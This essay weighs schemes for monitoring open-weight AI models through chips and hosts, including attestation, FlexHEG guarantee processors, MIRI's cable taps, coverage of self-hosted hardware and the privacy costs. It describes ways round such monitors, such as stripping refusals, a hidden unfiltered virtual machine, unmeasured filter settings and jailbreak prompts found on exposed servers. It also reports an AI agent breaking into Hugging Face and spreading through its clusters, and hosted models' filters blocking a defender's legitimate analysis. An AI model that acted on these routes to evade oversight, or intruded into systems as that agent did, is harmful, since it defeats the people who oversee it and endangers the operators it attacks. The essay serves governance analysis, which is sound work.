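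Since nobody can certify that a model is safe, the post suggests certifying that it is unaltered, so that chips would load only the versions that developers originally published. That would make it much less useful to strip the refusals from a model in ten minutes. But in the British and American tests, Kimi K3 attempted every attack with its original safeguards in place. The post also criticizes open-weight models for lacking the monitoring that closed models have, but its proposal would not provide any, because the check would end once the weights had loaded.

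The Substack writer andrekramermsc proposes a variant meant to prevent secret AI development. Chips would run only openly published weights, and several parties would have to approve further training. The chips would apparently still run a model with its safeguards removed if it were published on a public hub.

#### A hospital's fine-tune

If a hospital trains a certified model a little further on its own discharge letters, the model's hash no longer matches the certified one. The chip cannot distinguish the hospital's version from one whose refusals somebody has removed, because both are unknown files. Statistical fingerprints that trace a model's ancestry do not help, since both versions descend from the same original. Even compressing a model to fit a smaller machine changes its hash.

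The August post would therefore apply the rule only to dangerously powerful models, such as those at or above ASL-3, one of the levels at which Anthropic requires stronger safeguards. But a chip can't tell from an unknown file how capable the model is. It would probably have to go by size, so the rule would still block a hospital that wanted to fine-tune a large model.

An authority could test each altered version, though public hubs already hold a very large number of them. Alternatively, protected machines could record the fine-tuning and sign a statement of which original model and data were used. Petrie and Aarne report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are working on such records. Somebody would then have to decide whether the data were acceptable, but the hospital's data are confidential.

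It seems better to require approved filters around whatever model is running than to certify the model itself. The hospital could then change its model's weights freely, as customers of a managed endpoint can today. However, the filters would have to handle some new evasions, because someone who controls the weights could train a model to phrase harmful answers in ways a filter misses.

Either rule also requires the chip to recognise a model, which is difficult because model weights are large arrays of numbers, as are weather data. People will disguise their models if the chip runs anything that does not look like AI, but if it blocks everything without approval, somebody has to approve ordinary software such as weather forecasting programs. Petrie and Aarne consider automatic scanning of unmodified programs. Scanning would raise some false alarms, and a persistent user could keep trying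 until a forbidden program got through. They also consider a restricted set of programming tools that can express only permitted work. This is more robust, but every developer would have to use those tools.

### A guard processor in a sealed box

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would move the check out of software that the chip's owner controls. The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the idea, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part report on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". In the most robust version, all data and instructions would pass through this processor on their way in or out. It could certify facts about the work without revealing the details, and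 block work that breaks the rules.

If someone opens the enclosure, sensors trigger the deletion of the secret keys, and perhaps also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the chip. The rules can change after the chip has left the factory. Each update needs signatures from an agreed number of parties, say five governments out of seven, and a chip that has gone without an update for three months, for example, stops working. (This makes the update a kind of off-switch, with the political difficulties of the operating licences that Petrie has also proposed.)

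A guarantee processor could in principle enforce the rule about filters. The authorities could certify a particular package, such as Kimi K3 with certain safeguards, as safe to run anywhere by signing it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that many chips meant for inference might run only signed packages, so that only people doing development would need a licence for general computing. That is close to the full proposal, but they point out that it is risky, because people may discover what a model can do long after the authorities have irrevocably approved it.

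#### One model on 24 chips

When Kimi K3 runs across 24 chips, each chip holds only a fraction of the weights. Petrie and Aarne observe that each chip, viewed alone, may appear to be doing standard matrix multiplication. A guarantee processor with access only to its own chip's activity could not identify which model the chip was helping to run.

In Petrie and Aarne's design, the processors first form a group. The operator declares which chips will exchange data, each processor obtains the public keys of the chips it may send to, and the processors share encryption keys only with those chips. If the rules require it, an outside authority must approve the list. The processors can then combine their records into one statement about the whole job. When Petrie and Aarne were writing, Nvidia's confidential computing could not yet protect large groups of chips. The Blackwell generation now encrypts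 the direct links between GPUs in one system, which solves part of the problem.

But the rule might not apply to the group's 24 chips. Petrie and colleagues propose that small clusters could always run freely, because bad actors can get a few chips anyway and restricting small-scale work is largely futile. For the rule to cover the virus group, the authorities would have to set the limit below 24 chips, and lower it as each chip's memory grew.

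#### What the designers concede

FlexHEG's most promising tool against misuse is "controlled deployment", under which a model can run only on approved devices with its safeguards in place. It encrypts the weights so that they never leave those devices. This could let a developer distribute a closed model widely without losing control of it, and might appeal to developers that now hesitate between closed and open release. Developers cannot apply it to weights that anyone can download.

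The guarantee processor also cannot determine a user's intentions. For example, Petrie and colleagues note that if someone searches a computer system for weaknesses, the device cannot determine whether they mean to repair or exploit them. They expect FlexHEG to govern only the most computation-heavy AI, with smaller misuse left to intelligence agencies. In Dalrymple's original vision, the chip would check every rule by itself and report nothing. Petrie and colleagues now consider key parts of that vision infeasible, at least for early versions, partly because malicious intent is not a technical property that a chip can detect.

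An essay for the think tank IFP, by a co-author of the report, is more optimistic and presents such hardware as a way for users to prove that they have not misused AI. That is plausible for properties like the amount of training computation, but the longer report gives better reasons to doubt that users could prove the purpose of a prompt.

### Gomes's alternative to restricting open weights

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, bases a policy proposal on these designs. He notes that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have regions with GPUs. Most other countries have little prospect of training an advanced model, so downloading one is their main route to AI that they control. Gomes argues that restricting open weights would deepen their dependence and push use into places where nobody can supervise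 it. He proposes leaving the weights open and putting the safeguards in the chips, under an international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

He proposes three rules to begin with:

- Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
- The most capable models are bound to particular attested machines, to prevent unauthorised copying.
- Chips report to an authority at regular intervals, and lose some of their abilities if they fail to.

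Gomes says that these rules would not restrict how anyone deploys a model, so they would not require a misuse filter. The record of training runs would also miss the alteration that worries him most, which is removing a model's refusals. He notes that this takes negligible computing power, which would put it far below any threshold for large runs.

The rule against copying is hard to reconcile with Gomes's main aim, because a developer that publishes weights is inviting everyone to copy them. For the most capable models, an authority would have to choose between exempting open releases, which would leave the rule with little effect on them, and enforcing the rule, which would mean those releases were no longer open in the sense he defends.

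Against weapons and hacking, the hardware measure he lists is a cap on how much unattested chips may compute. The virus group would hardly notice. Suppose it wanted 300 answers of 500 tokens each, and Kimi K3 used all 2.8 trillion of its parameters for every token:

300 × 500 × 2 × 2.8 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations

An H100 at top speed does that much work in 14 minutes. (It could not hold the model, but a cap on computation does not measure that.)

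Besides hardware, Gomes wants software to filter outputs, along with legal liability and institutions. He sees adoption, not technology, as the main obstacle. His case for open weights may well be right, but the hardware he would add is meant mostly for large training runs. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make that focus explicit in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, arguing that governing the few companies at the frontier is more feasible and more desirable than governing the many smaller users of AI hardware.

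### Taps on the cables

The designs described so far all require a chip that its maker has not corrupted and that its owner cannot corrupt. MIRI's design does not require anyone to trust the chip. Cankaya's working paper on the design, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, recommends that researchers largely give up on building advanced processors that two rival states would both trust. Cankaya writes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades on the same problem and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

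He would monitor the cables that carry requests to and from a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips. An ordinary request would pass through the system as follows:

1. A simple device on the cable, called a network tap, copies the traffic and hashes it. The tap does not know which bytes are a prompt and which are something else.
2. The hashes go to the verifier, for example a foreign government's inspectors. The operator keeps the text and a list of what the traffic supposedly was.
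3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to enter the matching text into isolated computers inside the data centre, some trusted by the operator and some by the verifier.
4. These computers check that the text produces the same hashes, then run the model again with the declared weights to see whether it gives the same answer.
5. Screening software judges whether the model was an approved one and whether the use was forbidden.
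6. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the result goes to both sides, but the text stays inside.

Step 4 is difficult because AI chips round their results slightly differently depending on how many requests they process together. The operator has to record the size of each batch and other details so that the isolated computers can reproduce the rounding exactly.

Unlike the other designs, this one also checks what people use the model for. Cankaya considers forbidden use of an approved model the hardest violation to catch, and wants AI "inspector agents" to look for it. He lists as open questions how robust these agents would be and whether a specially trained model could hide malicious output in innocent-looking text.

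The random checks work well against an operator that cheats on a large scale. If a fraction *p* of the records are false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 1% of its records. It needs 3,000 checks to have the same chance of catching one that falsifies 0.1%. The method is attractive because the number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre.

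Random checks are much less likely to find one small customer. If the data centre answers a billion requests in three weeks and 300 of them come from the virus group, then 3,000 checks have less than one chance in a thousand of including any of the group's prompts. A 95% chance would take about ten million checks. Each check involves running the model again, and the screening software would still have to recognise the prompt as dangerous. A filter on every request is better for finding rare misuse, and random checks could help show that the operator had not switched the filter off.

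The arrangement also needs guards, inspections and defences against hidden signals at every monitored site. These measures may be reasonable for a treaty between the United States and China, but they would be excessive for supervising an ordinary company with a few racks of GPUs.

### Where attestation can fail

A signed report can be genuine and still mislead the person who checks it. Gloria Z, who is broadly hopeful about TEEs, describes ways this can happen.

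#### A filter that never runs

The measurement could include an approved biology classifier even if the software sends prompts straight to the model. The report would correctly show that the machine had loaded the classifier, but not whether any prompt had passed through it. The software might also call the classifier with its threshold set so high that it never flags anything. If that setting is stored outside the measured files, the report would look the same.

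Gloria Z thinks attestation may be most likely to fail because of incomplete measurement. The security firm Trail of Bits emphasised the same weakness when it audited WhatsApp's private AI system. The remedy is to measure the settings too, and to build the software so that the model can be reached only through the filter. The company Tinfoil, for instance, measures both its configuration file and the startup program that enforces it. A flaw in the operating system might still let someone change a program after it has been measured. These problems are hard, but most are familiar from ordinary computer security, and Gloria Z expects steady testing to reduce them.

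#### A machine in the wrong hands

The designers of TEEs were mainly concerned with hostile software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cautions that a TEE is not designed to be secure against a physical attacker, so anyone relying on one has to consider where the machine is. Someone with access to the hardware who extracts a signing key can produce reports about software that never ran.

Physical tampering matters much more when the misuser owns the machine than when they rent it from an honest host, which can use locked cages and cameras to keep people away from the hardware. FlexHEG's sealed enclosure is meant for machines the misuser owns, but Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, at a cost that is hard to estimate.

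#### The maker's keys

Every report ultimately depends on a certificate from a company such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia. Anyone who controls the company's signing keys could make a false report look genuine, even without the chip. An American regulator investigating an American customer might accept that risk, but the Chinese government would be much less likely to accept it from an American chipmaker. Gloria Z calls this her biggest open question. Open chip designs could reduce the dependence on chipmakers, as could keys derived from physical irregularities in each chip instead of supplied by the manufacturer. But such hardware is still much harder to audit than open-source software.

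#### A second virtual machine

A report covers only one protected virtual machine. The same computer can start a second one without the filters, and neither machine can inspect the other. The auditor then receives a true report about the approved machine but no information about the second. Gloria Z calls this a "gaping hole" in the plan to use trusted execution environments (TEEs) for governance.

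She gives an example of how much it could conceal. If a data centre has 10,000 chips that each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and the operator hides 1% of their capacity, the hidden part is equivalent to 100 chips and does 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. It would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict threshold for training in MIRI's proposed treaty, in:

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds ≈ 116 days

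Real training would take longer, since chips rarely work at top speed. Inspectors would have some months in which to notice.

A hundred hidden chips can do a lot of inference. If they are H100s, they can hold four copies of Kimi K3. Even if the chips ran at 1% of their top speed and the model used every parameter for every token, the four copies would produce about 30,000 answers a day, each 500 tokens long. The virus group needs one copy for 100 hours over three weeks. That is about 0.05% of what the 10,000 chips could do in that time, so an auditor who had accounted for 99.9% of the data centre's work could still have missed the whole project.

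Auditors could compare the declared work with the electricity and network traffic that the site uses. They could also send a machine timed queries about the data in its memory, which it can answer fast enough only if the declared model is stored there. Gloria Z considers such methods promising but knows of no settled design that would account for everything. FlexHEG would avoid the problem of the second virtual machine because its guarantee processor monitors the whole chip.

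An honest host could deal with this more simply by refusing to start virtual machines that lack approved software, at least on groups of chips large enough for the most capable models. This would need no new hardware, and it would stop the virus group from renting 24 chips and leaving out the filters. But every other customer on those chips would also need approval for their software, including researchers who rewrite their programs several times a day.

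### From products to proposals

Some of the technology that these schemes need is already in commercial use, and some exists only on paper.

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| In use | Protected virtual machines; signed reports from Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips; encrypted links between Blackwell chips; private chat services that run open-weight models in TEEs |
| Prototype or early experiment | The certificate check on AMD's virtual machines; a FlexHEG device that measures a chip's power use; exact re-running of a model with 4 billion parameters; an AI inspector that distinguishes training from inference |
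| Proposed | A certificate check in CUDA; a full guarantee processor and sealed enclosure on an AI chip; MIRI's complete system of taps and isolated computers; a reliable account of all the work in a data centre |

Ansari thinks that if a law required providers to run inference in TEEs, they could comply within two or three years by adapting what cloud companies already have. He is more cautious in his April survey, where he says that making attestation on AI chips strong enough for regulators to rely on still needs research. Such a law would suit managed endpoints best, and would do less about people who run a model themselves unless it also specified what hosts must refuse.

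FlexHEG is much further away. A 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, expressed hope for convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. The later IFP essay proposes about $30 million and three years of work to reach a mature prototype, which industry would then have to turn into a product. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add the hardware to their leading designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years. If Nvidia started work in December 2026, the new chips would displace the older ones between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. By then, the older chips would no longer be useful for training the best models, but they could still run finished ones.

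## How much use runs on hardware no scheme would reach

A monitoring scheme's coverage is the share of relevant use that runs on hardware the scheme reaches. A scheme for hosts or chips can have high coverage only if the third premise holds, that running a capable model needs hardware that few companies make or operate. Today that is mostly true of the largest open-weight models, but not of small ones, which run on a gaming card or even a phone and keep improving.

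### The memory a model needs

To run at full speed, a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. They take up:

bytes of memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, and people who run models at home usually compress them to 4 bits. This shrinks a model with 30 billion parameters from 60 gigabytes to 15, so it fits on one gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models that covers most of the size range. The table compares four of them with Kimi K3.

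| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Hardware that holds the 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, smallest | 0.9 billion | 1.8 GB | 0.45 GB | A phone |
| K2-Horizon, 7B | 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| K2-Horizon, 32B | 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB | One gaming card |
| K2-Horizon, largest | 375 billion | 750 GB | 188 GB | Three H100s |
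| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Released at 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 18 H100s |

Compression reduces quality somewhat, because 4 bits can distinguish only 16 values and 2 bits only four. The loss is usually small at 4 bits and much larger at 2. Kimi K3 loses nothing further at 4 bits because Moonshot trained it to work at that precision, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Someone could compress it to 2 bits to fit it on nine H100s, but the model would probably be noticeably worse.

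The formula gives a slightly low figure for Kimi K3 because the model's format also stores a scaling factor for each block of weights. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the download at 1.56 terabytes, which takes 20 H100s to hold. Newer chips have more memory, so fewer are needed. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's report, describes running the model on two machines with eight H200s each. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to Northflank (2026), but that is for commercial service to many customers at once.

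Memory is a much higher barrier than computation. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, but it has to keep all 2.8 trillion in memory. One H100 at top speed could therefore do the calculations for the virus group's 300 answers in about ten minutes, even if each answer ran to 10,000 tokens, including the reasoning that Kimi K3 always writes first. The group needs 20 H100s only to hold the weights.

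A group willing to wait for its answers might not need AI chips at all, and no scheme built into those chips would reach the ordinary server it could use instead. Some ordinary servers can hold more than 1.56 terabytes of standard memory, which is slower than the memory on an AI chip. The model uses 104 billion parameters for each token, which take up 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A good server can read about 500 gigabytes a second, so it could produce at most about ten tokens a second. At half that speed, all 300 answers would take a week. This is a rough estimate, and it assumes inference software that runs the model well on such a machine.

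Someone using a model of 30 billion parameters may own the graphics card it runs on, in which case there is no hosting company to ask about that use. The Chip Security Act would not help either, because its requirements cover chips for data centres.

### How soon a gaming card catches up

How much this matters depends on what a model of that size can do. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best open-weight models that could run on a single RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, performed as well as the best models of any kind had 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on a test of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's closed model o1 had scored in December 2024.

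If that lag still held, a model running on a gaming card today would match closed models from between December 2025 and June 2026, though probably not in practice. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in real work may be somewhat longer.

Osman's *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) suggests a good deal longer. It forecasts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as Z.AI's GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months, around the end of 2027. GLM-5.2 is a large open-weight model released in June 2026, and CAISI judged that it probably had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at the time. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), it performed about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released in February. If Osman is right, hacking skills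 that were at the frontier in February 2026 would take nearly two years to reach a gaming card.

Laptops with a lot of memory can run larger models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that fits on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. Its score on an index of test results kept by the firm Artificial Analysis rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. The improvement is real, but the article calls it a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, and doubling a score on this index doesn't mean doubling intelligence. The 2026 model also fits only after compression to around 2 bits per weight, and the score of 47 may well belong to the uncompressed version.

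Large open-weight models catch up with closed models sooner than small ones do. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap for hacking alone at six to seven months in October. A dangerous ability therefore tends to appear first in closed models, then some months later in open-weight models that need a rack of data-centre chips, and perhaps another year or more after that in models that run on a card anyone can buy. Monitoring through hosts and chips can help most between the second and third of these stages.

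### The chips already in service

Few companies make the data-centre chips that large models need. According to a chart on the data site Voronoi, the chips shipped in the last quarter of 2025 had the computing power of about 4.5 million H100s, with one newer chip sometimes counting as several H100s. Nvidia supplied 65.5% of this computing power and Google about 22%, while AMD, Amazon and Huawei shared the rest. If a government persuaded these five companies to add a reporting feature, it would cover nearly all new chips.

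A monitoring scheme for new chips would not cover the old ones. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an Epoch AI newsletter, estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If sales since then have merely held at the rate of 2025's last quarter, the total is now about 38 million. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 chips. Even if each of those had the computing power of three H100s, they would make up less than 1% of the total.

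People disagree about how long these chips will last. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still running. Sales have grown so fast that chips from the last two years would make up most of the world's computing power even if no chip ever wore out. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to oversee training, because old chips soon become a small share of the total.

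It is much less encouraging for anyone looking for misuse. Suppose every chip sold from January 2027 had a perfect reporting feature, years sooner than any designer expects, and the total stock doubled every year. By the end of 2029, the older chips would make up at most an eighth of the stock. Even if half of them had worn out, the rest would be equivalent to 19 million H100s. The virus group needs only one copy of Kimi K3, and the remaining chips, if they were actual H100s in groups of 24, could hold nearly 800,000.

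Requiring hosts to check their customers would work better here than adding a feature to new chips, because a host can check its customers however old its machines are. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But these companies don't rent out all of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Meta has no cloud business, and that the others also use chips for their own research and products.

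The remaining 29%, which would be about 5.8 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents, belongs to Chinese companies, smaller clouds, AI developers and a large group of owners that Epoch AI cannot break down further. Some of these owners are hosts that a law could reach, but a company or university that runs a model on its own chips has no host.

### Chinese chips and other countries' clouds

An American reporting rule would not bind Huawei, and Epoch AI attributes all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese customers. Those chips came to about 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, which is 3% of the world total but far more than a misuser needs. Kimi K3 does not depend on Nvidia. Moonshot also tested it on chips from other makers, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Chinese companies hold many Nvidia chips too, and Epoch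 AI's figures leave out smuggled ones.

Most AI computing power is in two countries. Gomes cites a 2025 Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Together, the two governments could oversee most large training runs.

The count of places to rent a GPU is quite different. Gomes cites researchers who found 49 public cloud regions with GPUs in the United States and China together, and 52 in the rest of the world. Someone who wants 24 chips can choose among all 101. The US government has some influence over many of the foreign ones because American companies run them or supply their chips, and BIS's November rules rely on that influence. An American rule about misuse would also need a way to make foreign hosts comply.

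### Open-weight models on hosted services

Large open-weight models are easy to find on hosted services. On July 27, the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, seven providers already offered the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts (Willison, 2026). Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At that price, the virus group's 300 long answers would cost $45, whereas renting 24 H100s for 100 hours would cost $4,800 even at $2 an hour per chip.

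Kimi K3's licence also gives Moonshot some power over the larger hosts. According to Willison, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million in any 12 months must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. Moonshot could require misuse filters as a condition of that agreement. This would restore some monitoring after the model's release, but only at companies that respect the licence.

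The share of all open-weight use that goes through such services is unknown. The most detailed public figures come from a report by OpenRouter itself and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share. Mozilla.ai's *The Misunderstood Small Model Market* objects that OpenRouter can count only requests that pass through its own service, while small models are built to run on people's own machines. (Mozilla.ai sells a tool for tracking local use, so it also has an interest in the matter.) OpenRouter's figures are therefore some evidence of which models people rent, but very little evidence of how many people run one themselves.

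### What a scan of exposed machines found

The best direct evidence on self-hosted models comes from people who left theirs open to the internet. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days scanning for machines running Ollama, a popular free program for running open-weight models. By default, Ollama answers only requests from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting lets anyone on the internet use the model. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 exposed machines in 130 countries. Of these, 36% appeared in the scans only once, while about 23,000 that kept appearing accounted for most of the sightings.

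The models were mostly small. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of all the versions the researchers saw were compressed to 4 bits per parameter. About 48% of the machines offered tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software.

Under one classification, 56% of the machines were on networks run by telephone and home internet companies. Under a second, 32% were on those networks and another 32% were on networks run by the largest cloud companies. If the second is right, about 56,000 machines were in the cloud companies' data centres, and those companies could have scanned for them too. The researchers could not identify the type of network for 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the classification.

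The researchers could also read the system prompts, the standing instructions for how a model should behave, for about a quarter of the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax. They judged that 7.5% of those could enable harmful activity, including hacking, fraud, harassment, theft of personal data and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. If the same proportions hold for machines, about 3,300 machines could enable such activity. At least 201 used a standard prompt for making the model ignore its safety rules.

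These figures are weak evidence about how common misuse is. The researchers saw the instructions but not what people then asked, and a novelist or a security tester might have written an instruction that could enable harm. The quarter whose instructions were readable may not resemble the rest. SentinelOne and Censys also sell security products, although their counts of machines are probably sound.

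The sample also covers only Ollama, not the other programs that run models locally, and only machines whose owners exposed them, perhaps usually by mistake. It misses anyone who kept the default setting, was behind a firewall or had no internet connection. The 175,108 machines are therefore a minimum for self-hosting, and they overrepresent careless people and would not include the virus group unless it was incompetent.

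The person using an exposed machine might not be its owner. SentinelLABS warns that an outsider can send requests to such a machine without an account, while the owner pays for the electricity. A chip or host that reported this use would point to the owner rather than the outsider.

### Which misuse needs a large model

The proposed schemes would cover some kinds of misuse much better than others. Fraud and spam need fluent text in large quantities, which small models already write well. If a gaming card produces 50 tokens a second, it can write a 50-token chat message every second, or about 1.2 million in two weeks. That is enough to send 48 messages to each of the 25,000 people the Chinese studio's fake dating personas talked to using Claude. Anthropic caught the studio because it used Claude. If the studio had run an open-weight model on its own card, no provider or host would have been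 involved, and no proposed scheme would have reached it.

Some misuse does take a lot of computation. If a government wanted a model with 30 billion parameters to read 1,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million citizens, it would need about 700 H100s running at a tenth of their top speed. An installation of that size is hard to hide from the companies that supply the chips, and export controls could make it harder to build. But the government would probably own the installation, so a host that monitored its use would have nobody to report the misuse to.

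Whether a monitoring scheme could reach hacking depends more on the size of the model than on the amount of computation. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which Kimi K3 also attempted, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and estimates that using all of them costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another large open-weight model. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Such jobs use far too little computation to reach any threshold meant for training, but at present they work best with models that need several data-centre chips. Filters on hosted services could therefore catch some of them, until models that fit on a gaming card become good enough.

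Biology is the hardest case to judge. The virus group needs very little computation, but the largest models presumably give an expert the most useful help. We can't assume that the lag AISI and Epoch AI measured in hacking also holds in biology, so it is unclear how small a model could be and still be dangerous. Size may not be the main limit, because a user can give a small model the relevant papers, as researchers did with the model trained on filtered data.

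## The privacy objection and the replies to it

Most of the use that hosts and chips could monitor is innocent, so a scheme that monitors the virus group has to monitor the hospital too. The sixth premise of the argument is that the harm prevented outweighs this loss of privacy. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), who want to govern AI through computing power, warn in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that monitoring computation could expose private information and trade secrets. Many of their proposals concern training. In his September survey, Ansari considers the problem worse for everyday use, because monitoring each query affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run.

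### Four objections to monitoring in the hardware

The most obvious objection is that prompts contain private information. In one evening, a person might ask a chatbot about a symptom, a debt and a failing marriage, and a company's prompts may contain unreleased code or the terms of a merger. O'Gara and colleagues point out that leaks from a monitoring mechanism might also speed up AI development by showing developers their competitors' breakthroughs. They also expect that the mechanisms would have to cover chips used by governments and armies. An army would then have to either trust the monitor with military secrets or exempt its own chips, which would leave a gap in the scheme.

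A second objection is that customers would find it hard to avoid a monitor built into the hardware. A customer who dislikes one provider's logging can now move to another, and providers have made exceptions to their logging rules partly to keep such customers. A hardware monitor would remove most of that competitive pressure. If Nvidia and the other large chipmakers all had to install the same monitor, customers would have few alternatives.

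Critics also fear that a government would use the monitor for other purposes. A filter that looks for questions about viruses can look for questions about a banned newspaper if someone changes its instructions. China's Counter-Terrorism Law already requires telecom and internet companies to give the authorities technical interfaces and help with decryption, according to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). O'Gara and colleagues accept that governments might misuse hardware mechanisms for control, but say it is unclear how much these would add to existing digital surveillance. They may add little where the state already watches its citizens closely, but could add a lot elsewhere. Foreign spies are a separate concern, since Bengio and colleagues warn that a well-resourced attacker could compromise some of these mechanisms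 and extract sensitive information.

The last objection is that many people choose open-weight models so that nobody can watch what they do with them. In February 2025, South Korea's data protection authority had DeepSeek's chatbot temporarily removed from local app stores because the company was sending users' data to firms in China and the United States without consent. People who run DeepSeek's published weights on their own machines avoid that problem, and compulsory monitoring would bring back a version of it.

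The number of people who use open-weight models for privacy is easy to overstate. Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited* gives cost as the main reason American companies switch to Chinese open-weight models, which it reports are 60–90% cheaper. Coinbase's chief executive said the switch helped cut the company's AI spending nearly in half. Airbnb uses such models through American vendors, so it still relies on a host. But switching to save money does not mean a company has agreed to let anyone read its prompts.

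### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, the model hub Hugging Face needed an AI model whose provider could not restrict its use. An AI agent had used a malicious dataset to break into the company's systems, then had stolen credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company wanted AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions.

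Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading models hosted by their developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the work required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and that the providers' filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in it left the company's systems.

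A compulsory filter in the chips, as strict as those on hosted models, would presumably have blocked GLM-5.2 too. A monitor that only kept records would have allowed the work, but it would have made another copy of the credentials during a break-in. An authority could exempt approved defenders, though a small company might not think to apply until someone had attacked it.

The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards in an internal test. This complicates the case for exemptions, because a developer testing dangerous abilities is an obvious candidate for one. Hugging Face does not regard the episode as an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines. A compulsory filter would make that advice hard to follow.

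### A million flags a day

Even an accurate filter mostly flags innocent people when misuse is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that people hold a billion sessions with AI models each day, one in a million is seriously harmful, and a filter catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 |
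| Flagged | 900 | 999,999 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,999,001 |

The chance that a flagged session is harmful is:

900 ÷ (900 + 999,999) ≈ 0.09%

For each harmful session it flags, the filter also flags about 1,100 harmless ones. If each flag takes five minutes to review, the scheme needs more than 10,000 reviewers working eight hours a day. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half the flags to be genuine.

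A rate of 0.1% may already be optimistic. In December 2026, more than 600 scientists wrote to EU lawmakers about scanning private messages for child abuse. TechRadar's *Chat Control* quotes them as saying that, for previously unknown images and for grooming, nobody can currently "build a reliable system with error rates below a few percent". At 2%, the filter in the example would raise 20 million false alarms a day. (The Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child abuse images, has dismissed such criticisms of scanning as misconceptions. The matching of known images, at least, is a much easier task.)

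The share of flags that are genuine also depends on what counts as harmful. If the definition includes petty fraud and one session in 10,000 qualifies, about 8% of flags are genuine, but most of those concern offences that would hardly justify reading a billion conversations.

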